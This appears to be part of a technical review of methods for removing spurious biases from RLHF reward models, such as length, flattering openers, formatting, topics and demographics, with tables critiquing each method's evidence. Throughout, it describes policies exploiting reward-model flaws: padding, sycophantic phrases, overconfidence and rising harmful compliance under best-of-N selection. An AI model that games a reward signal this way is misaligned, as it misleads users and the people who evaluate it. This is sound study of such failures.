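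The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of this measure. One counts a prompt if any of its 50 responses contains the phrase, and the other counts it only if all 50 do. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, a rate of 19.8% would mean that about 0.4% of responses contained it under the first definition and 97% under the second. The ranking of the three reward models is informative under either definition, but the size of the remaining problem is unknown.

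The theory predicts the conditional version's advantage on this dataset. The researchers added the phrase after the responses were labelled, so among preferred responses it carries no information about quality. Among all responses, however, 80% of those with the phrase are preferred, compared with 20% of those without it, so even a perfect reward model would violate the unconditional penalty.

The user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore tests whether the policy stops using a habitual opening and gives little evidence about whether it would contradict a user who was wrong.

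#### Misleading topics in reviews

The second experiment used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon, which the policy had to classify as positive or negative. Wang and colleagues filtered each training set so that all the positive reviews mentioned one topic, such as food on Yelp. The bias score measures how much mentioning a topic sways the policy towards one label, and zero is best. The table averages the results over three topics per dataset and shows the size of the bias but not its direction.

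| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy, topic present | Accuracy, topic absent | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ordinary | 70.1% | 69.0% | 13.9 |
| Yelp, unconditional | 97.7% | 97.2% | 3.8 |
| Yelp, conditional | 98.6% | 98.1% | 0.6 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 73.9% | 74.4% | 18.2 |
| IMDB, unconditional | 88.0% | 87.9% | 11.7 |
| IMDB, conditional | 57.6% | 60.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon, ordinary | 67.0% | 59.5% | 9.9 |
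| Amazon, unconditional | 65.3% | 58.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon, conditional | 82.4% | 84.2% | 1.8 |

On IMDB, the conditional version had the lowest bias but was much less accurate than the ordinary reward model. Low bias means little in that case, because a policy that guessed at random would have no bias. The conditional penalty was three times as strong on IMDB as on the other two datasets, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

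Neither version was best on every dataset. The unconditional version was far more accurate on IMDB but slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model on Amazon. A developer would need unbiased test data to choose between the versions, and could also train on that data if there were enough of it.

#### Length

For length, Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies with the conditional MMD penalty, varying the number of bins, the penalty's strength and the KL weight. They also trained 56 policies on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a length penalty. At similar lengths, the best policies trained with the MMD penalty won more comparisons against the starting model than the others did.

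They also used the reward models to rank 50 responses to each prompt. Stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. This suggests that the bias towards length shrank, but the same trend would appear if the models had begun to reward brevity.

#### Discrimination

The last experiment used 35,567 examples from a public dialogue dataset, chosen because they contained words about age, gender, race or other demographic attributes. Wang and colleagues grouped them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. The researchers then asked the trained policies to make decisions about people, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The scores below measure how strongly demographic attributes affected those decisions, so lower is better.

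| Model | Attributes stated | Attributes implied by a name | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.007 | 0.334 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |

Both versions reduced the overall score, and GPT-4o's judgements of general answer quality changed little. However, when names implied the attributes, the conditional version reduced the effect of age from 0.261 to 0.060 but increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

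### When longer answers really are better

All of these methods assume that Z adds nothing to quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this for length. It compared concise, unrestricted and detailed answers, and found that the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. It attributes this to the extra information in detailed answers, though its judges were language models, which may have a length bias of their own. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another method for removing length bias, also questions whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero.

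Suppose half of all answers are long, and that 70% of the long answers are good but only 40% of the short ones. A perfect reward model gives good answers 1 and bad answers 0. Long answers then average 0.7 and short answers 0.4, so the unconditional penalty treats the perfect reward model as biased. To be independent of length, a score must give each value to the same share of long and short answers. The best it can do is:

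| Score | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40%, all good | 40%, all good |
| 1 | 30%, all bad | 30%, all good |
| 0 | 30%, all bad | 30%, all bad |

The middle row shows the drawback, which is that bad short answers get the same score as good long ones. If a developer uses the score to choose between one random long answer and one random short answer, with ties broken at random, the chosen answer is good 77.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would achieve 82%, failing only when both answers are bad. Always choosing the longer answer would achieve 70%.

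Forcing the reward to be independent of length therefore helps if the original length bonus is so large that the longer answer always wins, but it hurts if the bonus is too small to outweigh a real difference in quality, because that reward model would already achieve 82%.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general limit of this kind for yes-or-no predictions. If a prediction is independent of group membership, the error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of "yes". This is because the prediction must be "yes" for the same share p of both groups, and each group's error rate is at least the distance between p and its true rate. In the example, the true rates are 0.3 apart, so the two error rates average at least 15%. In the flattery dataset, they are 0.6 apart, so the minimum average is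 30%.

The unconditional penalty can push training away from a perfect reward model even if length does nothing to improve an answer. Suppose skilled writers tend to write more, and their answers are better for other reasons. Padding an answer would not change a perfect reward model's score, so it is already counterfactually invariant to length. But it still gives long answers higher scores on average, which the penalty discourages.

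A better goal is to remove the effect of length among answers of equal quality. The perfect reward model in the example meets this goal, because all good answers score 1 whatever their length. Fein and colleagues adopt the goal for mathematics problems, where they can hold correctness fixed while varying wordiness, and they warn that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect. For open-ended questions, however, holding quality fixed requires measuring it, which is what the reward model is supposed to do.

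### Naming and measuring the feature

Many features are harder to measure than length. Wang and colleagues identified demographic attributes by searching for keywords, including "old", "white", "black" and "native". These words also appear in sentences unrelated to age or race, so the search can put responses in the wrong bin. The penalty then acts on differences other than the intended ones.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems when they can edit the feature directly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, as it should for some requests. For the pairs where it should not, they trained the policy so that its responses to the two prompts would earn the same average reward.

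Those averages can't be compared directly because they again include the constant C(x), which depends on the prompt. Demir and colleagues therefore swap the demographic words in one set of responses and score both sets under the same prompt, so that the constant cancels. They report smaller differences between groups without a loss of overall quality. Their method changes how the policy learns but does not correct the reward model they used, which gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

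Independent evidence on the MMD penalty is limited. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left it out of a comparison on flattery because the penalty's code was not public.

Even if a feature is measured perfectly, a policy could exploit many others. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that ODIN and the MMD penalty both require developers to specify the spurious features, which are hard to anticipate in full. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, the answers became shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate. They surveyed 30 published remedies, including ODIN and the MMD penalty, and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one problem with another in this way. A developer could also penalise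 confidence, but would first have to notice the overconfidence.

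## Training reward models when the irrelevant features are unknown

ODIN and the discrepancy penalty can't help when nobody knows which irrelevant features a reward model has learned. To separate those features from quality, some methods add training pairs in which irrelevant features no longer predict the label. Others make the reward model store different kinds of information in separate parts of its internal representation.

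Researchers usually justify these methods with a causal graph, but preference data alone can't show which features make an answer good and which merely accompany good answers. Each method therefore relies on an assumption about how quality differs from irrelevant features.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) assume that a response's quality depends on the prompt but that irrelevant features, such as bold type, do not. For example, instructions for boiling an egg are useful only to someone who asked about eggs.

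Their method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt gets two preference pairs from other prompts alongside its own. These six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original, and simple rules label the other 14:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own answers meets a borrowed one. The prompt's own answer wins, even if the judge originally rejected it.
- In six pairs, both answers are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

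Suppose the judges like bold type, and a prompt asks how to boil an egg. The preferred answer is bold and the rejected one is plain. One added triple contains the egg prompt, the plain egg answer and a bold answer about tax returns. The egg answer is labeled the winner, so a reward model that relied on bold type would get this pair wrong. Another triple contains the egg prompt, the bold tax answer and a plain tax answer, and is labeled a tie.

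If 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones use bold type, then half the winners and half the losers in the eight mixed pairs use it, so bold type doesn't predict which answer wins in those pairs.

But the original pairs, which still favour bold type, stay in the training data. A reward model could give every off-topic answer 0, a plain on-topic answer 5 and a bold on-topic answer 6. It would fit all 14 added labels and still reward bold type. Liu and colleagues state that the added pairs remove the causal effect of such features on the label, but this example shows that the labels don't guarantee it. A policy in training mostly writes on-topic answers, so it could still exploit the one-point bonus for bold type.

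#### Results with selected and trained policies

The method weakened the preference for length. Liu and colleagues started from about 700,000 preference pairs and trained a model that reads two answers together and predicts which is better. Of the pairs the method added, they kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. With best-of-8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, the average length of the selected answers fell from 3,072 characters to 1,770, and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 36.9% to 47.7%. With best-of-64, the win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

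They also trained policies with DPO, using the responses that the reward model ranked best and worst out of five for each prompt. The length-controlled win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with RRM. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, ODIN's policy scored slightly higher than RRM's (8.39 against 8.31). The tie pairs contributed little. Without them, RRM's policy had a win rate of 51.7% and an MT-Bench score of 8.44. DPO here is fairly mild optimisation, because the policy learns from a fixed set of responses and doesn't keep searching for new ones that the reward model overrates.

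To test RRM on a bias that the method does not explicitly target, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in the training data, then added it at random to candidate responses. Best-of-N sampling selected responses with the phrase less often when it used RRM than when it used the ordinary reward model. Because the phrase appeared in the training data, the test doesn't cover biases that first appear during optimisation.

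#### Gains that move between categories

RewardBench's preference pairs fall into four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later retrained RRM as a baseline. The table shows how RRM changed accuracy relative to an ordinary reward model in each study. All the models started from Gemma-2-9B.

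| Study and type of reward model | Average | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, compares two answers | 80.6% → 84.2% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, compares two answers | 81.2% → 82.5% | 77.5% → 74.7% | 85.9% → 87.3% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, scores each answer | 79.1% → 83.5% | 69.3% → 73.1% | 91.2% → 94.4% |
| Lu and colleagues, scores each answer | 83.1% → 84.4% | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% |

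The average rose in every study, but safety and reasoning each improved in some studies and got worse in others. The datasets differed, and Lu and colleagues had to adapt the tie labels to a model that gives single scores, so the studies are not exact replications.

The labelling rule may explain why safety sometimes suffers. If a prompt asks for help with a crime, a refusal borrowed from another prompt, such as "I can't help with that", is a better answer than detailed instructions. But the rule labels the instructions as preferred because they were written for that prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that even rejected answers are acceptable responses to their own prompts, which is often false for harmful requests.

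Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own method, which also uses relevance as a clue to quality. The method learns to predict the prompt's embedding from the response, and uses the prediction error as an extra signal when training the reward model. By itself, the signal identified the preferred answer in a pair only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding it to training still raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 83.1% to 85.4%, but accuracy on the safety category fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, which depart from what the prompt literally asks for. They switch the signal off for the most extreme pairs, which only partly solves the problem.

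The method nearly removed the reward model's preference between longer and shorter rewrites of the same answer. The ordinary reward model favoured one of the two lengths in about 75% of pairs. But in best-of-8 sampling, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected win rate did not change.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues developed Crome, a method meant to teach a reward model what makes one relevant answer better than another. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, reads a prompt and its two answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy and completeness. Changing one attribute at a time, it then writes improved versions of the rejected answer and degraded versions of the preferred one. The reward model is trained to score each improved version above its original and each degraded version below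 its original.

Crome also adds tie pairs by placing two answers under an unrelated question, much as RRM does. If Δ is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, the loss for the pair is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This term is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. (The paper's full formula has the wrong sign in front of it, which would reward large differences.) All other pairs use the usual preference loss.

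Crome makes about ten rewrites for each original pair, then keeps the added pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original, which has 60,000 pairs.

#### Who decides what counts as quality

Srivastava and colleagues call the listed attributes causal, but this claim rests on the language model's judgement. In one of their examples, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the causal attributes. To reduce accuracy, it writes that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter, and to reduce format quality, it removes the table.

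Format matters when a user asks for a table, but Srivastava and colleagues name formatting as a typical spurious feature. If the language model that lists the qualities of a good answer is biased toward tables and headings, it can list format on prompts where format is irrelevant, and Crome will then train the reward model to have the same bias.

The example also shows that Crome doesn't always treat length as an unknown feature. To reduce conciseness, Gemini pads the answer with phrases such as "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!", and Crome labels the padded version as the worse answer. Crome can therefore train directly against padding, even though no developer has named it. Crome could also overcorrect, because Gemini lists omitting essential details as a way to make an answer more concise.

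Crome produced a weaker reward model when it used a weaker language model. With Gemini, its average accuracy on RewardBench was 5.3 points higher than RRM's. With the open model Gemma-3-27B, the lead was 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that Crome's strength comes from its method and not only from the language model's knowledge, but the halving of the lead suggests that a good part of it does come from that knowledge.

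#### Whether a rewrite changes only one thing

When language models rewrite text, they often change more than they are asked to. *RATE* (2024), which measures how strongly an attribute affects a reward model's score, reports unintended changes, including to grammar and tone. It corrects for them by rewriting the text twice.

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer a score of 3. A language model shortens the answer, which lowers the score by 1, but also fixes some typing errors, which raises it by 0.5. The short version scores 2.5, so length appears to be worth only half a point. If the language model then lengthens the short version, the result is a long answer without the errors, which scores 3.5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect of 1 point. The correction works if both versions contain the same unintended changes.

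Crome compares a rewrite with its original, so unintended changes can become correlated with the labels. Some may cancel out, because a trait that the language model adds to every rewrite will appear in the winning answer when the rewrite improves the answer and in the losing answer when it degrades it. Others, such as changes in length, do not cancel out. More complete answers tend to be longer and less complete ones shorter, so length would predict the winner in both kinds of pair.

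Srivastava and colleagues recognise this problem, and their main remedy is the tie pairs. Placing the longer and shorter versions under an unrelated question trains the reward model to ignore length there. This has the same weakness as RRM, because the reward model can still score longer answers higher when they are on topic. They describe the effect similarly, saying that the ties train the reward model to reward bullet points only if the answer is relevant.

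They tried another kind of tie that could close this gap. The language model rewrites a rejected answer to match the quality of the preferred one while keeping the rejected answer's style, and the rewrite and the preferred answer are then labelled a tie under their original prompt. The rewrites did not match the quality perfectly, but this version did best on a test of robustness to irrelevant changes, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every version with tie pairs beat the version without them.

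Crome also includes a proof that errors in the learned reward grow only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious feature, which rules out the side effects that the tie pairs are meant to correct.

#### Accuracy and robustness

Srivastava and colleagues report gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points in average RewardBench accuracy and 13.2 points on safety. Averaged over three training runs, the gains for the model that compares two answers were 5.3 and 12.4 points. The table also includes accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, and on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench examples in ways that mostly preserve their meaning. The changes include typos, extra quotation marks, paraphrases and irrelevant code.

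| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | reWordBench | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers, ordinary | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| Compares two answers, RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Compares two answers, Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| Scores each answer, ordinary | 79.1% | 69.3% | 61.5% | 74.6% |
| Scores each answer, RRM | 83.5% | 73.1% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
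| Scores each answer, Crome | 85.5% | 84.1% | 69.8% | 74.0% |

Crome was no better than the others on UltraFeedback. One would expect this if it had stopped using cues that predict the labels only in that dataset, but it may also have learned things from the added data that UltraFeedback does not test.

Srivastava and colleagues did not train Crome on the changes in reWordBench, so its result there is the best evidence that it resists biases held out of its training. Crome did better than the baselines on 21 of 23 types of change. However, the changes lowered Crome's accuracy by 19.8% in relative terms and RRM's by 21.5%, so much of Crome's lead on reWordBench comes from being more accurate before the changes. Srivastava and colleagues also had to rebuild the benchmark from its published description because the original data were not available.

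#### Best-of-N results

For each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts, Srivastava and colleagues used Crome and the ordinary reward model to select one response each from N generated by Gemma-2-9B, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two. At N = 4, Crome's selection won 28.1% of comparisons and lost 13.9%, and the rest were ties. At N = 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The gap widened because there were fewer ties. At both values of N, Crome won about 67% of the comparisons that were not ties, so its advantage in these did not grow with stronger optimisation.

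In the safety results, Crome slowed a decline but did not stop it. WildGuardTest measures how often a model complies with harmful prompts, including disguised ones.

| N | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Selecting from more responses increased harmful compliance for all three reward models. Crome's lead over the ordinary reward model grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points, but its harmful compliance rate still rose by 7.2 points. Its large gain on RewardBench's safety category therefore led to only a small gain in the safety of selected responses. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy against Crome with reinforcement learning, which would usually be a harder test.

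### Compressing what the reward model sees

Rewriting data takes many calls to a language model. An alternative is to restrict the information that reaches the reward model's final layer. *InfoRM* (2024), by Miao and colleagues, uses an information bottleneck, a technique for keeping only the information that helps with a prediction. The reward model converts each response into a short list of random numbers z and calculates the score from that list. As set out in an extended version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), training maximises the average of

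log σ(r(z⁺) − r(z⁻)) − w · (KL⁺ + KL⁻),

where w is the strength of the bottleneck. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of z for one response lies from a fixed distribution that is the same for all responses. If the two are identical, z contains no information about the response and the penalty is zero.

If the fixed distribution is a standard normal, a number with mean m and variance s² adds ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²) to the penalty. A feature stored with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 adds about 2.3. Training keeps the feature only if it improves the predicted preferences by more than w times that amount.

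The bottleneck removes information that does not help to predict the labels. If judges favour longer responses, length helps to predict the labels, so the bottleneck tends to keep it unless encoding it takes many bits. Miao and colleagues also use the compressed representation to detect when a policy has been over-optimised.

### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose as an alternative to ODIN and the discrepancy penalty, extends InfoRM. It converts the reward model's embedding h into two lists of numbers: z_c for causal factors and z_n for non-causal ones. Only z_c feeds into the score. Another output layer, called the adversary, tries to predict the preference from z_n. Training minimises

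L_pref + 0.001 · K_c + 0.001 · K_n + 0.001 · L_rec − 0.05 · L_adv.

- L_pref is the usual preference loss, calculated from z_c.
- K_c and K_n are bottleneck penalties on the two lists.
- L_rec is the squared error when another layer reconstructs h from both lists together. It discourages the model from throwing information away.
- L_adv is the adversary's preference loss. The adversary tries to make it small, while the rest of the model tries to make it large.

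Yang and colleagues train the adversary and the rest of the model together using gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the rest of the model. The adversary learns to find information about the preference in z_n, and the rest of the model learns to remove that information.

#### Why the split need not be causal

These losses separate information that predicts the label from information that does not, but spurious features also predict the label. If an opening phrase appears in 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, storing it in z_c lowers the preference loss, while storing it in z_n helps the adversary predict the label. Training therefore favors putting the phrase in z_c, among the supposedly causal factors. The bottleneck on z_c discourages this, but it dis­courages storing real signs of quality just as much.

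Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, up to a transformation that loses no information, under stronger conditions. The data must come from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently, such as one group of judges who like long answers and another who like short ones. The learned factors must also have the same distribution in every environment. The training losses don't use environment labels or enforce this second condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that CausalRM finds the causal factors.

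#### Tests of the reward model

The experiments nevertheless showed large improvements in robustness. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected answers in a dialogue dataset. In the test set, they added it to 30% of each, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. They used knowledge of the phrase when training with ODIN and the discrepancy penalty, but not with CausalRM.

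| Reward model | Accuracy on similar dialogue | Accuracy on other dialogue datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Discrepancy penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM had reached 72.3% accuracy on similar dialogue without the planted phrase, so it lost only 1.7 points, while the ordinary reward model lost 11.4. The loss terms in the training objective do not explain this difference well. Compression seems to matter more than the adversary. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.3 points, while removing both bottleneck penalties lowered it by 24.6 points, to less than 50%.

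Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN, 0.09 for the discrepancy penalty and 0.03 for CausalRM. Using only correct solutions holds correctness fixed, but the groups also contain solutions to different problems, so the test doesn't show how lengthening a particular solution would change its score.

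In another test, Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer in a solution, without using a language model to rewrite anything. When they made a correct answer wrong, CausalRM lowered the score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model and 29% for InfoRM. The figures were similar when they corrected a wrong answer. This is good evidence that CausalRM's score depends more on the final answer, but it doesn't show which irrelevant features also affect the score.

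#### Results after reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems each policy answered correctly in test sets from the two sources used in training and in five other problem sets.

| Reward model | Same sources | Other problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
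| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

GoalRM trains the reward model's internal features to distinguish preferred from rejected responses, without separating causal from non-causal factors. CausalRM improved on the ordinary reward model by 6.2 points on the same sources and 6.5 on the others, while GoalRM improved on it by 4.7 and 5.4. The causal split therefore accounts for at most a small part of CausalRM's gain.

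InfoRM's collapse came largely from formatting. Its policy increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the checker could not find an answer to mark. Yang and colleagues used the recommended settings for InfoRM, which included a bottleneck 100 times as strong as CausalRM's. A weaker bottleneck might have prevented the collapse.

In dialogue comparisons judged by Qwen3-Max, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% and lost 12.1% against the ordinary reward model's policy. Against GoalRM's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other language models also preferred CausalRM's policy overall.

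These PPO runs used reward models trained on the original data, which did not contain the planted phrase, and did not include ODIN or the discrepancy penalty. The evidence for CausalRM's advantage over those two methods therefore comes only from tests of the reward model. It is unknown whether a policy would have learned to use the phrase.

### What several judges can reveal

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) look for conditions under which the non-spurious factors can be recovered from data. They prove that if a developer can measure the spurious feature, everything independent of it is recoverable, provided that changes in the feature affect the rest of the data richly enough. Like the unconditional discrepancy penalty, this method discards real quality that happens to vary with the feature.

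Ng and colleagues tested this case with small language models, BERT and GPT-2. One dataset contained the planted phrase "Yes, you are right.", and another consisted of shoe reviews, where positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They varied how often the cue agreed with the correct label and recorded each method's worst accuracy. With the planted phrase, the worst accuracy was 63% for their method, 54% for the discrepancy penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. On the shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. They did not train any policies against these reward models.

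The paper has a separate theorem for unknown spurious features but does not test it on text. The theorem uses the differences between judges. Suppose one judge looks at accuracy, clarity and length, and another looks at accuracy, clarity and humour. Both judges use accuracy and clarity, so the method would keep those two and discard length and humour. The theorem assumes that each judge's reward is a weighted sum of the underlying factors and that the weights vary enough between judges.

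The method finds the right factors only if every judge uses every real sign of quality and no spurious feature influences all of them. If the second judge never checked accuracy, the method would discard accuracy as well. If both judges favored long answers, the method could not distinguish length from a real sign of quality. Adding judges would help only if at least one of them ignored length.

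## Correcting known biases inside a finished reward model

A developer can't always retrain a reward model. It may come from another organisation without its training data, or someone may notice a bias only after the model is in use. Several methods therefore correct the score, or the internal activations that produce it, without retraining. PAR and similar transforms also reshape a finished score, but they treat two responses to a prompt alike if their scores are equal. Correcting for a named feature, such as length, can lower one of those scores and leave the other unchanged.

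### Subtracting the average score for each length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per word. The right number is hard to choose because reward models use different scales. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is a sum,

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y),

where r* is the score without the bias and b changes gradually with length. They also assume that r* does not vary with length on average. The average score of responses of a given length then shows how large b is at that length, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons.

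For example, suppose 200-word responses score 1.0 on average and 400-word responses score 2.5. A 200-word response that scores 2.0 is 1.0 above the average for its length, while a 400-word response that scores 3.0 is only 0.5 above. The shorter response therefore ranks higher after calibration, even though its original score is lower.

Few responses have exactly the same length, so the method fits a short straight line to the scores around each length, giving more weight to responses close to that length and less to outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the average absolute rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A version that first subtracts a fixed length penalty raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, and the worst-affected model lost only about 1 point. A similar correction for headers,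 lists and bold text raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

The method can introduce a bias if longer answers really are better. In the earlier example, 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones were good, and a perfect reward model gave good answers 1 and bad answers 0. Calibration subtracts each group's average score, which is 0.7 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. Good answers then score 0.3 if they are long and 0.6 if they are short, so the calibrated model is biased against length.

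#### Trends across prompts and within them

Like ODIN's correlation penalty, calibration pools responses to different prompts, which can create a new bias within each prompt. Suppose scores rise by 0.1 points per 100 words among answers to any one prompt, but by 0.5 points across the whole dataset, because prompts that call for long answers happen to have higher constants C(x). Subtracting the overall trend leaves a slope of −0.4 points per 100 words within every prompt.

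Fein and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they applied the calibration to five reward models, each scoring 64 candidate answers per AlpacaEval prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before, even though the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

### Removing a direction from the activations

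Fein and colleagues' own method edits the reward model's activations just before it calculates the score:

1. Collect two sets of responses that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. For length, these were wordy and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems.
2. Run the reward model on every response and record h, the list of numbers in its final layer at the last token.
3. Average h within each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
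4. For a new response, replace h with h′ = h − α(pᵀh)p, where α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, nothing is left along p.
5. Apply the reward model's original output layer to h′.

If the output layer is linear with weights w, the edit subtracts

α(pᵀh)(wᵀp)

from the score. The factor pᵀh measures how strongly the response shows the feature, and wᵀp measures how much the reward model rewards it. If the model penalises the feature, wᵀp is negative and the edit gives points back. The same procedure can therefore correct a bias for or against length.

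Here is an example with only two activations. Suppose h averages (1, 1) for concise solutions and (4, 5) for wordy ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the output weights be (1, 1), and compare a wordy wrong answer with a concise correct one:

| Answer | h | Original score | pᵀh | h′ | Edited score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy, wrong | (2, 6) | 8 | 6 | (−1.6, 1.2) | −0.4 |
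| Concise, correct | (3, 1) | 4 | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0.36 |

The edit reverses the ranking but also shrinks the difference between the scores from 4 points to 0.76. Score differences can shrink in real reward models too. In one of the models Fein and colleagues tested, removing a direction for expressions of uncertainty cut the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones from 20.2 points to 5.2. If all differences shrank by that factor, training with the same λ would restrain the language model about as much as training on the original score with λ almost four times as large. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after any such correction.

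#### Newer models that penalise long answers

Fein and colleagues tested three models from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one based on DeBERTa. Each had to score a correct solution to a grade-school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the wordy correct ones 477. The table shows how often each model succeeded before and after the edit.

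| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias towards longer text. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues trace to training data that developers curated to discourage wordiness. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but these models often penalized padded correct solutions so heavily that a wrong answer scored higher. The edit recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of them, but much less in Skywork-Llama-8B.

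#### Hedged answers

The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. When they hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the edit, hedging changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points.

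An ideal reward model would favour direct answers when it can identify the right answer and hedged ones when it can't. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer about 98% of the time on questions it could answer and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong. After the edit, the figures were 65% and 39%, revealing a useful difference between the two groups that the original preference for directness had hidden.

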